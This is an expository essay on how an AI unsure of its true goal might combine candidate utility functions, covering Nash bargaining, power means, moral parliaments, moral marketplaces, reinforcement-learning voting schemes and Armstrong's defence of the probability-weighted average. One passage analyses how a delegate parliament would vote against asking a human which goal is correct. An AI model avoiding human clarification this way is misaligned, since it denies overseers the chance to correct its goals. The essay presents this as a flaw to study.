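The soft-minimum reacts more strongly to moderate losses, but its factor levels off at about 20, so a sufficiently unlikely candidate can end up with nothing. The Nash factor has no ceiling, so in the budget example a reading with a credence of one in a million would still get a millionth of the money, compared with half under the strict minimum. For the same reason, an option with no gain under some candidate has a product of zero, however good it is under the others, which amounts to a veto.

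### Between the average and the minimum

Economists have a family of functions that includes the probability-weighted average, the Nash product and the strict minimum. With a disagreement point of zero, the *power mean* with exponent *r* is

M = ( Σ pᵢ uᵢ^r )^(1/r)

When r is 1, M is the probability-weighted average. As r falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest score. When r is near 0, uʳ is close to 1 + r log u, so the sum is close to 1 + r Σ pᵢ log uᵢ. Raising this sum to the power 1/r gives, as r approaches 0, the exponential of Σ pᵢ log uᵢ, which is the Nash product.

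In the budget example, the best share for humans satisfies

(1 − x)/x = 9^(1/(1 − r))

for every exponent below 1, so one can watch the choice move along the family.

| Exponent | Share spent on humans | Probability-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| −3 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Minus infinity (strict minimum) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

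The soft-minimum also ranges from the average to the minimum, but the functions in between are different. Replacing *u* with log *u* in its formula gives exactly the logarithm of the power mean with exponent −β. As β goes to 0, the soft-minimum of the log scores therefore becomes Nash bargaining. In that limit the soft-minimum is an average, which puts no extra weight on the worst case, so all the caution in Nash bargaining comes from the logarithm.

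According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Cousins has shown that a particular set of axioms about welfare allows only the weighted power means. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) adds that for every finite exponent below 1, maximising the mean rewards moving utility from those who have more to those who have less. Neither result singles out exponent 0, which gives the Nash product. Exponent 0 is the only one for which the best option stays the same when someone rescales one candidate's scores. Someone with a trustworthy common scale therefore has less reason to choose the Nash product over, say, an exponent of −1.

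Developers could apply the same family to language models. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a separate reward function for each of several groups of people from their feedback on a model's answers, and combines the values with an exponent of 1, 0 or minus infinity. It treats learning what each group prefers as a statistical problem and choosing the exponent as a normative one. These groups all have a real claim on the outcome, though, like the known goals in the Bottles games.

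### When a compromise wins

Unlike the flat frontier, a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt includes an option that is good under both candidates. Option A scores 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 under both. The agent may also choose a lottery over these options, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash bargaining selects B for any credence in the first candidate between 0.3 and 0.7.

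The limits follow from the effective weights. At B both gains are 0.7, so the weights are proportional to the credences. Shifting some probability from B to C lowers the first candidate's gain by 0.7 for every 0.3 it adds to the second's, which is worthwhile only if the credence in the first is below 0.3. The probability-weighted average involves the same comparison, so it chooses B over the same range of credences. The rules differ only outside that range. With credences of 0.1 and 0.9, they choose as follows.

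| Rule | Expected scores | Probability-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0, 1 | 0.90 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.23, 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Strict minimum | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 |

Here the Nash choice is a lottery with a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of C. The chance of B is the credence in the first candidate divided by 0.3, so it rises smoothly with that credence until it reaches 1. Maximising the average instead switches the choice abruptly from C to B as the credence passes 0.3, so a tiny error in the credence could reverse the decision. The two options have almost equal averages at that point, though, so the error would lower the average only slightly.

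Nash bargaining also handles cases where a literal split would be absurd. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, blocking both partially kills them all, and blocking neither leaves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries alive. The rescuer is equally torn between a view on which all these animals count the same and a view on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence would be the worst option on both views. Counting the survivors, saving the giraffes scores (10, 10), saving the canaries (20, 5) and blocking neither (18, 9). With a disagreement point of zero the products are 100, 100 and 162, so Nash bargaining leaves both shafts alone. (The paper's own table has 16 and 8 for blocking neither, which still gives the largest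 product, 128.)

However, Nash bargaining does not always prefer a compromise to a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two candidates, two basic options and every lottery between them, the Nash solution coincides with the random dictator point if the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point. The anti-utopia point gives each candidate its lowest score among the options, and the random dictator point gives the expected scores if one candidate, drawn by credence, chose alone. In the budget example the anti-utopia point is (0, 0). The AI could therefore draw lots, with a 10% chance of spending everything on humans and a 90% chance of spending everything on videos. The expected scores would be 0.1 and 0.9, the same as if it divided the budget, so Nash bargaining would be indifferent between the two plans.

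This happens because each candidate's score for a gamble is already an average over the possible results, and the logarithm is taken afterwards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show the effect with two acts and two equally credible theories. The first act gives the theories scores of 2 and 1 in one state, and 1 and 2 in another, equally likely state. The second gives them 2 and 1 in both states. In either state, both acts give one theory 2 and the other 1. Nash bargaining still ranks the first act higher, because its expected score is 1.5 under both theories, which makes its product 1.5, against 1.41 for the second.

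They doubt that anyone drawn to splitting a donation between poverty and animal welfare would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. The problem is worse for an AI that should avoid a disaster under either reading, since nine times in ten the lottery satisfies neither. Taking the logarithm of each possible result before averaging would rule the lottery out. But then an agent certain of R1 would no longer rank gambles as R1 does, since it would refuse every plan with any chance of a zero result.

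One might defend the lottery on the grounds that if many people drew lots, their donations would be divided in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, which they would rather treat separately. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of the probability-weighted average is better than Nash bargaining, partly because of the lottery and partly because the Nash choice depends on whether the agent makes its decisions together or one at a time. The published version, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023), keeps this conclusion.

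### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant (2022) argues more enthusiastically for maximising the product in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The *geometric expectation* raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, whereas the ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. Garrabrant uses "geometric rationality" for a group of techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation. One is Nash bargaining, where the probabilities describe uncertainty about whose utility function counts. Another is Kelly betting, which sizes each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

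Garrabrant's argument for Nash bargaining starts from two older rules for combining people's utilities. A utilitarian maximises the average utility and an egalitarian maximises the lowest, so both need a common scale, which may not exist. Garrabrant shows that some choice of scales always makes the two recommend the same thing, and that this is the Nash solution. In the budget example, multiplying R1's scores by 10 and dividing R2's by 0.9 makes both equal 1 at *x* = 0.1. The weighted average is then 1 for every possible split, so a utilitarian finds *x* = 0.1 as good as any other, and an egalitarian prefers it because the lower of the two scores is highest there. But the scales come from the solution and not from any fact about how the candidates compare, so someone who thinks that a real common scale exists has no reason to adopt them.

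*Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* sets out a strong argument for Kelly betting. If a fair coin multiplies your wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails, the ordinary expectation is a gain of 5% per toss, but the geometric expectation is a loss of about 5%. After 50 heads and 50 tails, you would have about half a percent of your money left. When gains and losses compound like this, the geometric expectation is the better guide. According to the essay, it is the worse guide if many people take the bet once and share the results. Neither situation resembles that of an agent with several candidate utility functions, where one candidate is right and stays right, so nothing compounds.

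Only the argument from uncertainty about identity might apply, and it is weaker than it looks. In the essay's example, the last 1,000 people on Earth choose between a 51% chance that everyone survives and a plan that saves 500 of them at random. A self-interested person who didn't know which of the 1,000 they were would choose the first, because it gives them a 51% chance of surviving rather than 50%. The geometric expectation of lives saved favours the second, because any chance of saving no one reduces that expectation to zero. Uncertainty about who you are therefore doesn't by itself favour the product. Garrabrant's reason for favouring it is fairness. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes the resulting agent as trying to be fair to its own parts, which is also why the agent gives up the Independence axiom of standard decision theory.

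Fairness is a good reason to care about each party's gain when the parties are people. It is less clear why an AI should be fair to the reading "make videos of happy humans" if that reading is mistaken. The better argument for maximising the product of the candidates' gains is that the AI doesn't know which reading is mistaken and has no common scale for weighing the possible errors.

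## The moral parliament: delegates who negotiate and vote

The moral parliament describes a negotiation, whereas Nash bargaining specifies only where one should end. Delegates represent each candidate in an imagined assembly, where they make deals and vote, and the agent does what the assembly decides. Philosophers devised the idea for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, so the candidates were originally moral theories rather than an AI's possible reward functions.

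The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009), in the blog post *Moral Uncertainty: Towards a Solution?*, sketched it as a metaphor that left much open but seemed roughly right to him. He imagined someone with a credence of 0.1 in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and 0.9 in egoism. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on minor issues to get their way on a major one. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

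### From credences to a decision

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) turned the sketch into a procedure. It takes the decision, the options and the credences as given, and runs as follows.

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, one percentage point of credence is worth one delegate, and finer credences need a larger parliament.
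2. The delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion.
4. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

The last step is proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives 90 delegates a reason to bargain with the remaining 10, who would otherwise have a 10% chance of imposing something the 90 think terrible. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49.

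But the lottery will sometimes pick an option that nearly everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but have the agent take the option with the most votes. Bostrom's post had already proposed this. Real politicians would eventually notice, but Newberry and Ord point out that we can stipulate what imaginary delegates know. Most voting systems reward voters for misreporting their preferences, and Newberry and Ord suggest that a similar stipulation could stop delegates from doing so.

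### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and she divides her credence among four moral views.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
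| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Human Welfare, Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare are forms of utilitarianism that differ in whose welfare counts, and each permits only the option it ranks best. Vertebrate Welfare counts pigs but not clams, and Animal Welfare counts both. No Pork forbids eating pork and allows everything else. Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

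If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the option most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry. The Human Welfare delegates care only mildly, since they would lose only some pleasure at one meal. The delegates of the other three views strongly oppose the pie, and the Animal Welfare delegates oppose the linguine just as strongly. No one strongly objects to the curry. Each vote for the pie or the linguine raises the chance of a result that some delegates think seriously wrong, so those delegates will try to remove that chance through negotiation.

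This argument doesn't work for a single dinner, because the Human Welfare delegates would agree to curry only in return for votes on some other motion. Curry is their least favourite option, so by agreeing to it they would exchange a 40% chance of their favourite for the certainty of their worst.

The pretended lottery can also backfire. Suppose the delegates make no deals and all 20 No Pork delegates, who don't mind whether Kira has linguine or curry, vote for curry. The pie then gets 40 votes and the other dishes 30 each, so Kira eats the pie although 60 delegates think it wrong. Those 60 could have prevented this by voting together, but they had no reason to, because they believed the pie had a 40% chance however they divided their votes.

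### What an AI would have to specify

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of methods, and concede that a complete specification might be about as hard to find as the ideal form of government. A person can fill the gaps with judgement, as Newberry and Ord do in the dinner case, but an AI that used a parliament to combine its candidate utility functions would need the gaps filled explicitly.

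Someone has to choose the motions that delegates vote on. Newberry and Ord leave this to common sense, but the choice can determine the result. If the only motion in the budget example were "all humans or all videos", no delegate could vote for a split. Letting delegates add options helps only if they can find good ones. For a large decision, every candidate, including the wrong ones, would need a delegate who can plan well for it. The designer must also decide how much the parliament should decide in one sitting.

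The delegates also need beliefs about one another, since a delegate who knows exactly how little the other side will accept can offer no more than that. The delegates' false belief that a lottery decides the vote is easy to stipulate in a thought experiment. But if the delegates were capable programs, the designer would have to keep them from inferring the real voting rule from earlier decisions.

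Finally, the negotiation needs a protocol that settles who makes offers, whether deals bind, and what happens if talks fail. In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves calls Bostrom's version underspecified and fills the gap with Nash bargaining, using the random dictator point as the disagreement point. Greaves notes that this version gives almost no guidance once the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. Such a theory never gains from a deal, so the product of the gains is zero for every option. Actual voting would handle this case better, because indifferent delegates can sell their votes.

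### The budget example

In a parliament of 100 delegates, 10 represent R1 ("make humans happy") and 90 represent R2 ("make videos of happy humans"). Suppose each delegate wants the highest expected score for its own candidate, knows how the other side scores every split, and can make binding deals. If talks fail, the delegates expect a lottery.

Without deals, every delegate votes for its candidate's extreme option. If a lottery actually decided the outcome, the expected scores would be 0.1 and 0.9, while plurality voting would put the whole budget into videos.

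When the delegates can make deals, they look for a split that both sides prefer to the lottery. On the flat frontier the two scores always add up to 1, so *x* = 0.1 is the only split that leaves neither side worse off, and both sides are indifferent between it and the lottery. The outcome under Newberry and Ord's procedure therefore depends on how the delegates break this tie. If they agree to the split, all 100 vote for it and humans get a tenth of the budget. If they don't, the 90 votes for videos win and humans get nothing.

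On the rounded frontier, where each score is the square root of the share spent, both sides can gain by negotiating. The lottery still gives scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but any split that gives humans between 0.01 and 0.19 of the budget is better for both sides. The split they reach within that range depends on the protocol. Nash bargaining with the lottery as the disagreement point gives humans about 0.03 of the budget if all 100 delegates count as separate parties, and about 0.08 if R1 and R2 bargain as two equals.

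| Procedure | Share for humans, flat frontier | Share for humans, rounded frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no deals | 10% chance of everything, otherwise nothing | The same |
| Plurality, no deals | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiated split | 0.10, if the delegates agree | Between 0.01 and 0.19 |

### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord show that the rival approaches to moral uncertainty are parliaments with special procedures. Following one's favourite theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is approval voting, in which delegates approve as many options as they like, but with deals and tactical votes forbidden. The probability-weighted average is range voting under the same restrictions. Each delegate scores every option, and the highest total wins. The problem of finding a common scale then becomes one of how delegates should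 score the options. They might use one absolute scale, or they might all have to give their worst option 0 and their best 1.

On the flat frontier of the budget example, each of these three procedures spends everything on videos. On the rounded frontier, the average gives humans about 1% of the budget, and the other two procedures still give them nothing. The parliament differs from these procedures mainly because its delegates bargain, and Newberry and Ord argue that bargaining lets it reach compromises that the average cannot. Suppose one theory scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, a second theory scores them the other way round, and both score option C at 0.45. Whatever the credences in the two theories, either A or B has an average score of at least 0.5, so the average never picks C, though Newberry and Ord think a parliament could.

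Whether the parliament chooses C depends on the delegates' attitude to risk. With equal credences, the lottery between A and B gives each theory an expected score of 0.5, so delegates who maximise their expected score would reject C. They would accept compromises that beat the lottery, such as the splits on the rounded frontier, but not worse ones. To get C, the designer would have to make the delegates risk-averse, a further choice that the theories themselves may not support.

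### Majorities that go in a circle

Newberry and Ord also raise a serious objection to their own proposal, based on the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Suppose that an agent has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options as follows.

| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament's preferences run in a circle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome. If the parliament first votes between two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins.

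An agent that makes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have made. This happens because its delegates cannot concede a decision that matters little to them in exchange for a later one that matters more. Negotiating every decision together would remove the problem, but the negotiation would be far too complex to work out.

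Newberry and Ord reply that a rule can hardly avoid this fault without becoming fanatical, which means letting a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes dictate the choice. They rely on Nick Beckstead's 2013 proof that, under ordinary uncertainty about facts, every approach is reckless in this way, too timid about large stakes, or intransitive, meaning that its judgements can run in a circle. So rival rules have faults too, though that doesn't make intransitivity any less of a fault. Newberry and Ord also admit that problems like these push people towards the probability-weighted average.

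### Dividing resources instead of votes

Kaczmarek and colleagues find it intuitive to split a donation in line with one's credences, and they model the agent's mind on a market. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. Nash bargaining determines the contract, and the disagreement point is the result of everyone spending alone.

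In the budget example, R1's representative owns a tenth of the money and spends it on humans, while R2's representative spends the rest on videos. Whether the frontier is flat or rounded, no contract would make both better off, so the market gives *x* = 0.1 without the delegates having to break a tie.

Contracts matter when the representatives' efforts would otherwise cancel out. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. She can give shares *f*, *c* and *m* of her savings to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The utilitarian score is 10f − 10c + 3m, and the anti-natalist score is −10f + 10c + 3m. If each representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, both scores are 0, as if Jane had done nothing. If they agree to spend everything on malaria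 nets, which is the Nash solution, both scores are 3.

Plant (2022), one of the three, notes in the earlier essay *Wheeling and dealing* that such trades may fail when one side is much richer, because the richer side can afford to let the other cancel out a little of its spending. A partial trade can still help. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, Jane's representatives would score 6 and −6 on their own. If each moved 0.2 of the total budget to malaria nets, the scores would rise to 7.2 and −4.8.

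Many choices involve nothing divisible. For these, Kaczmarek and two colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. The winner decides, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the man has a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the three finds randomising in such cases plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to take the option the lottery would be most likely to pick, so the man is not pushed. This is close to Newberry and Ord's device, and it also leaves a minority theory with nothing when it has nothing to trade.

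Plant describes other ways an indivisible choice could go. In one example, a person would enjoy eating meat, has a credence of 0.4 that it is seriously wrong, and otherwise thinks it permissible. The majority of delegates could overpower the minority, but the minority holds a share of the person's future time and money and could refuse to cooperate later. Plant therefore expects a trade over time, in which the person orders a salad now and, for example, does more charity work later.

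Plant also argues that if the person expects studying ethics to change their credences, the representatives who stand to lose resources will oppose it. This is a problem for an AI that could ask a human which candidate is right. On the rounded frontier, dividing the budget by credence gives scores of 0.32 and 0.95. Suppose the human's answer would settle the matter and the delegates expect it to favour R1 with probability 0.1. Asking would lower their expected scores to 0.1 and 0.9, so both sides would vote against it, even if asking used no resources. Asking would guarantee the right candidate a perfect score, but no delegate represents the aim of finding out which candidate is right. Plant wonders whether the parliament needs some undecided members.

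### Votes inside a reinforcement-learning agent

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built small working versions of the vote, with agents acting in grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley will hit a number of people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit a bystander or, in some versions, pushes a large man into its path. A utilitarian theory counted every harm equally, while a deontological theory counted only the harms that the agent caused.

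Their *Nash voting* gives a voting agent for each theory the same budget per episode. At each step, the agents cast votes for or against every action. The system weights the votes by credence, carries out the action with the highest total and deducts the cost of the votes from the agents' budgets. The agents learn by competing, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own votes. The method is named after this equilibrium and has no direct connection with Nash bargaining.

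With only one decision per episode, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people stood on the track, because neither voting agent had a reason to save votes and both used all of them. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the voting agents didn't know how many lives the second would involve, they saved votes if the first was minor. This is some evidence that delegates facing several motions will concede the less important ones.

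Nash voting was worse at finding compromises. In one version, the agent could push the large man, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger number, X. The utilitarian scores for these options were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley looks like a reasonable compromise, but Nash voting almost never chose it. It occasionally did when the voting agents had been trained without knowing which theory they were facing. Agents that knew the opposing theory apparently used that knowledge to outvote it instead of compromising.

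Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, *variance voting*, involves no tactical voting. The system estimates how good each action is under each theory, divides by how widely that theory's values typically vary between actions, and adds the results weighted by credence. The division sets the theories' scales automatically. The system chose the compromise when the credences were similar, and its choices also depended on how many people were at risk.

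It has a different fault, which is that its scales depend on which options are available. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never chose this action, but adding it often made the agent do nothing where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. When the formula is applied to a single decision with five people on the main track and one bystander on the other, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 0.5. With the doomsday action available, that threshold rises to about 0.89. Nash voting was immune to this. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either method over the other, and suggest that the choice depends on the theories and the setting.

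Some later planners combine moral theories without voting. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks the theories and gives higher-ranked ones priority. Theories of equal rank need a further method, in which arguments based on each theory attack or fail to attack a plan. A ranking is simpler than a parliament, but it gives lower-ranked theories no votes to trade.

### Software and language models as delegates

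The *Moral Parliament Tool* from the research organisation Rethink Priorities (announced in Shiller 2024) is software that applies the idea for donors. Its delegates represent worldviews, each of which combines a moral theory with values and attitudes to risk, and they divide a fund among charitable projects. The user sets the make-up of the parliament and the allocation method. A companion survey, *Metanormative Methods*, covers social welfare functions, several kinds of voting and bargaining, and the option of following a favourite theory. The tool is useful for seeing how much the result depends on the allocation method, but users must decide for themselves which method to use.

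A developer can use language models as delegates that actually argue. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an Automated Moral Parliament, in which AI delegates represent frameworks such as deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. When an AI system faces a contentious moral question, the delegates debate possible answers and vote, believing that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome. The researchers hope the delegates' compromises would restrain a system that might otherwise seek power.

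Experiments so far have tested parts of such a system. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language-model agents bargain over how to allocate resources in a clinical scenario. One agent uses a policy document that sets out one of six ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, libertarianism and care ethics, while the other has no framework. Since the scenario and constraints stay the same, differences in the allocations can be traced to the framework. The experiment measures how an ethical framework changes a negotiator's behavior, but because only one agent has a framework, it doesn't test how delegates would reconcile rival theories or weight them by credence.

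*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) varies how the models take turns. In its round-robin format, two agents each give one of five verdicts and explain it. The second agent sees the first's answer before replying, and the debate ends when they agree or after four rounds. As the title indicates, the format affects the verdicts. A parliament's designer would therefore have to justify the speaking order as well as the voting rule.

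Discussion can also push a group in one direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge well-known moral dilemmas, either alone or in groups. The models rated how acceptable a decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, and those in groups gave a further private rating after the discussion. Groups were more willing than single models to approve of breaking a moral norm for the greater good, as human groups also tend to be. These models were not delegates for assigned theories, so a parliament might behave differently. If it behaved the same way, negotiation would favour utilitarian options more than the utilitarian delegates' share of the seats would justify.

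## The probability-weighted average: the case against a separate cautious rule

The cautious rules all give up some average score in return for protection. In the budget example, the probability-weighted average is 0.90 when the AI spends everything on videos (*x* = 0), but 0.82 under Nash bargaining and 0.59 under the soft-minimum with β = 10. Defenders of the average object that if the credences and scores already contain everything the agent knows about its goal, the agent should expect the option with the highest average to be best. They argue that any rule that picks something else must leave out part of what the agent knows.

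### The robot that goes left for ever

Armstrong makes the point with a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate rewards it for each turn on the left-hand square, the other for each turn on the right-hand square, and neither rewards the centre square between them. The robot gives 50.1% credence to the left-hand reward and 49.9% to the right-hand one, so to maximise the average it should go left and stay there for ever. This looks like a Goodhart effect, because a tiny difference in credence has made one candidate irrelevant.

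Armstrong replies that an advocate of either candidate would have endorsed, in advance, a policy of committing to the likelier one. Suppose someone who cared only about the right-hand reward had to choose the robot's policy before learning which candidate would turn out likelier. If the robot shuttled between the two ends, it would spend one turn in four on the right. If it committed to the likelier candidate, it would have an even chance of spending every turn there, an average of two turns in four. Shuttling to be fair to both candidates would therefore halve each one's expected reward.

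The argument assumes that the right candidate is as likely as the wrong one to come out ahead. Armstrong points out that this assumption fails when learning favours simple proxies over the real goal, and the budget example is such a case. There, R1 has the lower credence because all the evidence is video, so nobody who cared about happy humans would have agreed in advance to follow the likelier reading.

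### Caution inside the candidates

Armstrong's main argument compares the average with the strict minimum. He imagines an AI that knows which features of the world might matter but not which of them really do, and sorts the features into three classes:

- V1 features are good roughly in proportion to how much of them there is.
- V2 features are necessary. If one of them, such as the existence of conscious minds, drops to zero or below, everything in V1 becomes worthless.
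- V3 features are disastrous when they go negative, as with suffering. A feature at level *v* incurs a penalty of e^(−v), which grows very fast as *v* falls.

Class *i* has Nᵢ possible members, of which nᵢ really belong, and each way of choosing the real members gives one candidate utility function:

Uσ = (sum of the chosen V1 features) × (1 if all the chosen V2 features are positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the chosen V3 features)

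Armstrong's U is the average of these candidates if all are equally likely, and μ is their minimum. An AI that maximises U already protects every feature that might matter, because letting one V2 feature go negative reduces U by n₂/N₂ of the V1 total, and each V3 penalty counts at n₃/N₃ of its full size. An AI that maximises μ treats every feature that might matter as if it does. In Armstrong's extreme case, there are a trillion trillion possible V2 features and only one matters, but μ falls to zero if any of them goes negative.

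The minimum does even worse when something has already gone wrong. Suppose that the V1 features all matter and add up to 1,000, that one of 100 possible V2 features matters, and that one of the 100 has gone negative. Leaving V3 aside, U is 990 and μ is 0. The AI can now cut the V1 total from 1,000 to 1 in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of repairing the broken feature. This would reduce U from 990 to about 1 but raise the expected value of μ from zero to one millionth, so a μ-maximiser would do it.

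The other cautious rules differ on this deal. If we divide all the scores by 1,000 and set β = 10, the soft-minimum falls from 0.46 to 0.001, so an agent using it would refuse. An agent using Nash bargaining with a disagreement score of 0 would accept if it had to answer yes or no, because the product is zero whenever one candidate gains nothing. If it could draw lots, it would accept with a probability of about 1%, its credence that the broken feature matters.

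Armstrong's central claim is that any good reason for using a minimum, or a smooth minimum, is also a reason to improve the candidates. Someone who thinks the average will lead to a particular problem should ask how bad the problem is and what would be worth giving up to avoid it, then adjust the scores accordingly. In the budget example, a world where the AI neglects people might be much worse than R1's score of 0 suggests. Suppose R1 instead gives a score of −L to any split in which humans get less than a tenth of the budget. Spending nothing on humans now averages 0.9 − 0.1L, and spending a tenth averages 0.82. If L is greater than 0.8, the AI spends exactly a tenth on humans, as it would under Nash bargaining. But the caution now rests on an explicit claim about how bad neglect would be, which people can debate and revise in light of evidence.

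We can rewrite two of the cautious rules as averages of this kind. Maximising the soft-minimum is the same as maximising the probability-weighted average of −exp(−βu), and Nash bargaining maximises the average of the logarithms of the gains. When the result of every option is known, an agent using either rule behaves like one that averages candidates whose scores drop steeply towards the bottom. Armstrong would want a reason to think the candidates have that shape.

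An earlier example shows how averaging can produce caution. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes a robot that loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. If the robot knows only about the baby, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases that people also value. If it treats the baby as one example of something valuable, it can estimate how many of the other objects matter. If it estimates that people value one in six of them, at 10 points each, its best route takes nine turns and runs over two objects, for an expected loss of about 12.3 points. People tend to underestimate how many things they value, and the robot can learn this from their repeated corrections. If it raises its estimate to one in three, it runs over only one object.

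Armstrong says that his argument is not fully proven and that he took more care over U than over μ. He also accepts a practical case for the minimum, since people who try to write down every trade-off may get some badly wrong. A commenter on his post raises the possibility of an adversary. Someone driving across a minefield can't assume the mines were placed at random, because whoever laid them was trying to hit the vehicle. The driver has to plan for the worst placement, much as a μ-maximiser would. This is a good reason to use a minimum, but only when something is working against the agent.

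### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known formal argument for averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 proved a theorem about combining different people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that uses little more than the rules of probability and also works for candidates. The proof has two conditions. The first is expected utility theory, under which each candidate, and the agent overall, values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. The second is a Pareto condition. If every candidate rates one gamble at least as highly as another, so does the agent, and if any of them also rates it strictly higher, so does the agent.

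Let V(a, b) be the agent's overall value for an outcome that scores *a* under R1 and *b* under R2, with V(0, 0) = 0, and suppose that the AI may leave money unspent. Consider two gambles on a fair coin:

1. On heads the AI spends 0.3 of the budget on humans and 0.6 on videos. On tails it spends nothing.
2. On heads the AI spends 0.3 on humans and nothing else. On tails it spends 0.6 on videos and nothing else.

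Both gambles have an expected score of 0.15 under R1 and 0.30 under R2, so by the Pareto condition the agent must value them equally. Each is worth the average of its two results, so V(0.3, 0.6) = V(0.3, 0) + V(0, 0.6). R1 rates a certain 0.3 as highly as a 30% chance of the whole budget, and R2 scores both at 0, so V(0.3, 0) = 0.3 × V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, 0.6) = 0.6 × V(0, 1). Therefore V(0.3, 0.6) = 0.3 × V(1, 0) + 0.6 × V(0, 1), where V(1, 0) and V(0, 1) are fixed weights. The same steps work for any scores, so an agent that meets both conditions must maximise a weighted sum. On the flat frontier, a weighted sum is highest at one end unless the two weights are equal.

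The result doesn't require the Pareto condition to hold exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the condition fails by at most some small amount, the agent's utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, proves a similar theorem for a person who is unsure which theory of value is true. If the theories and the person's overall ranking all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the person respects any agreement among the theories, the overall ranking maximises the probability-weighted average. The theorem doesn't cover theories that violate the axioms or rank everything as equally good.

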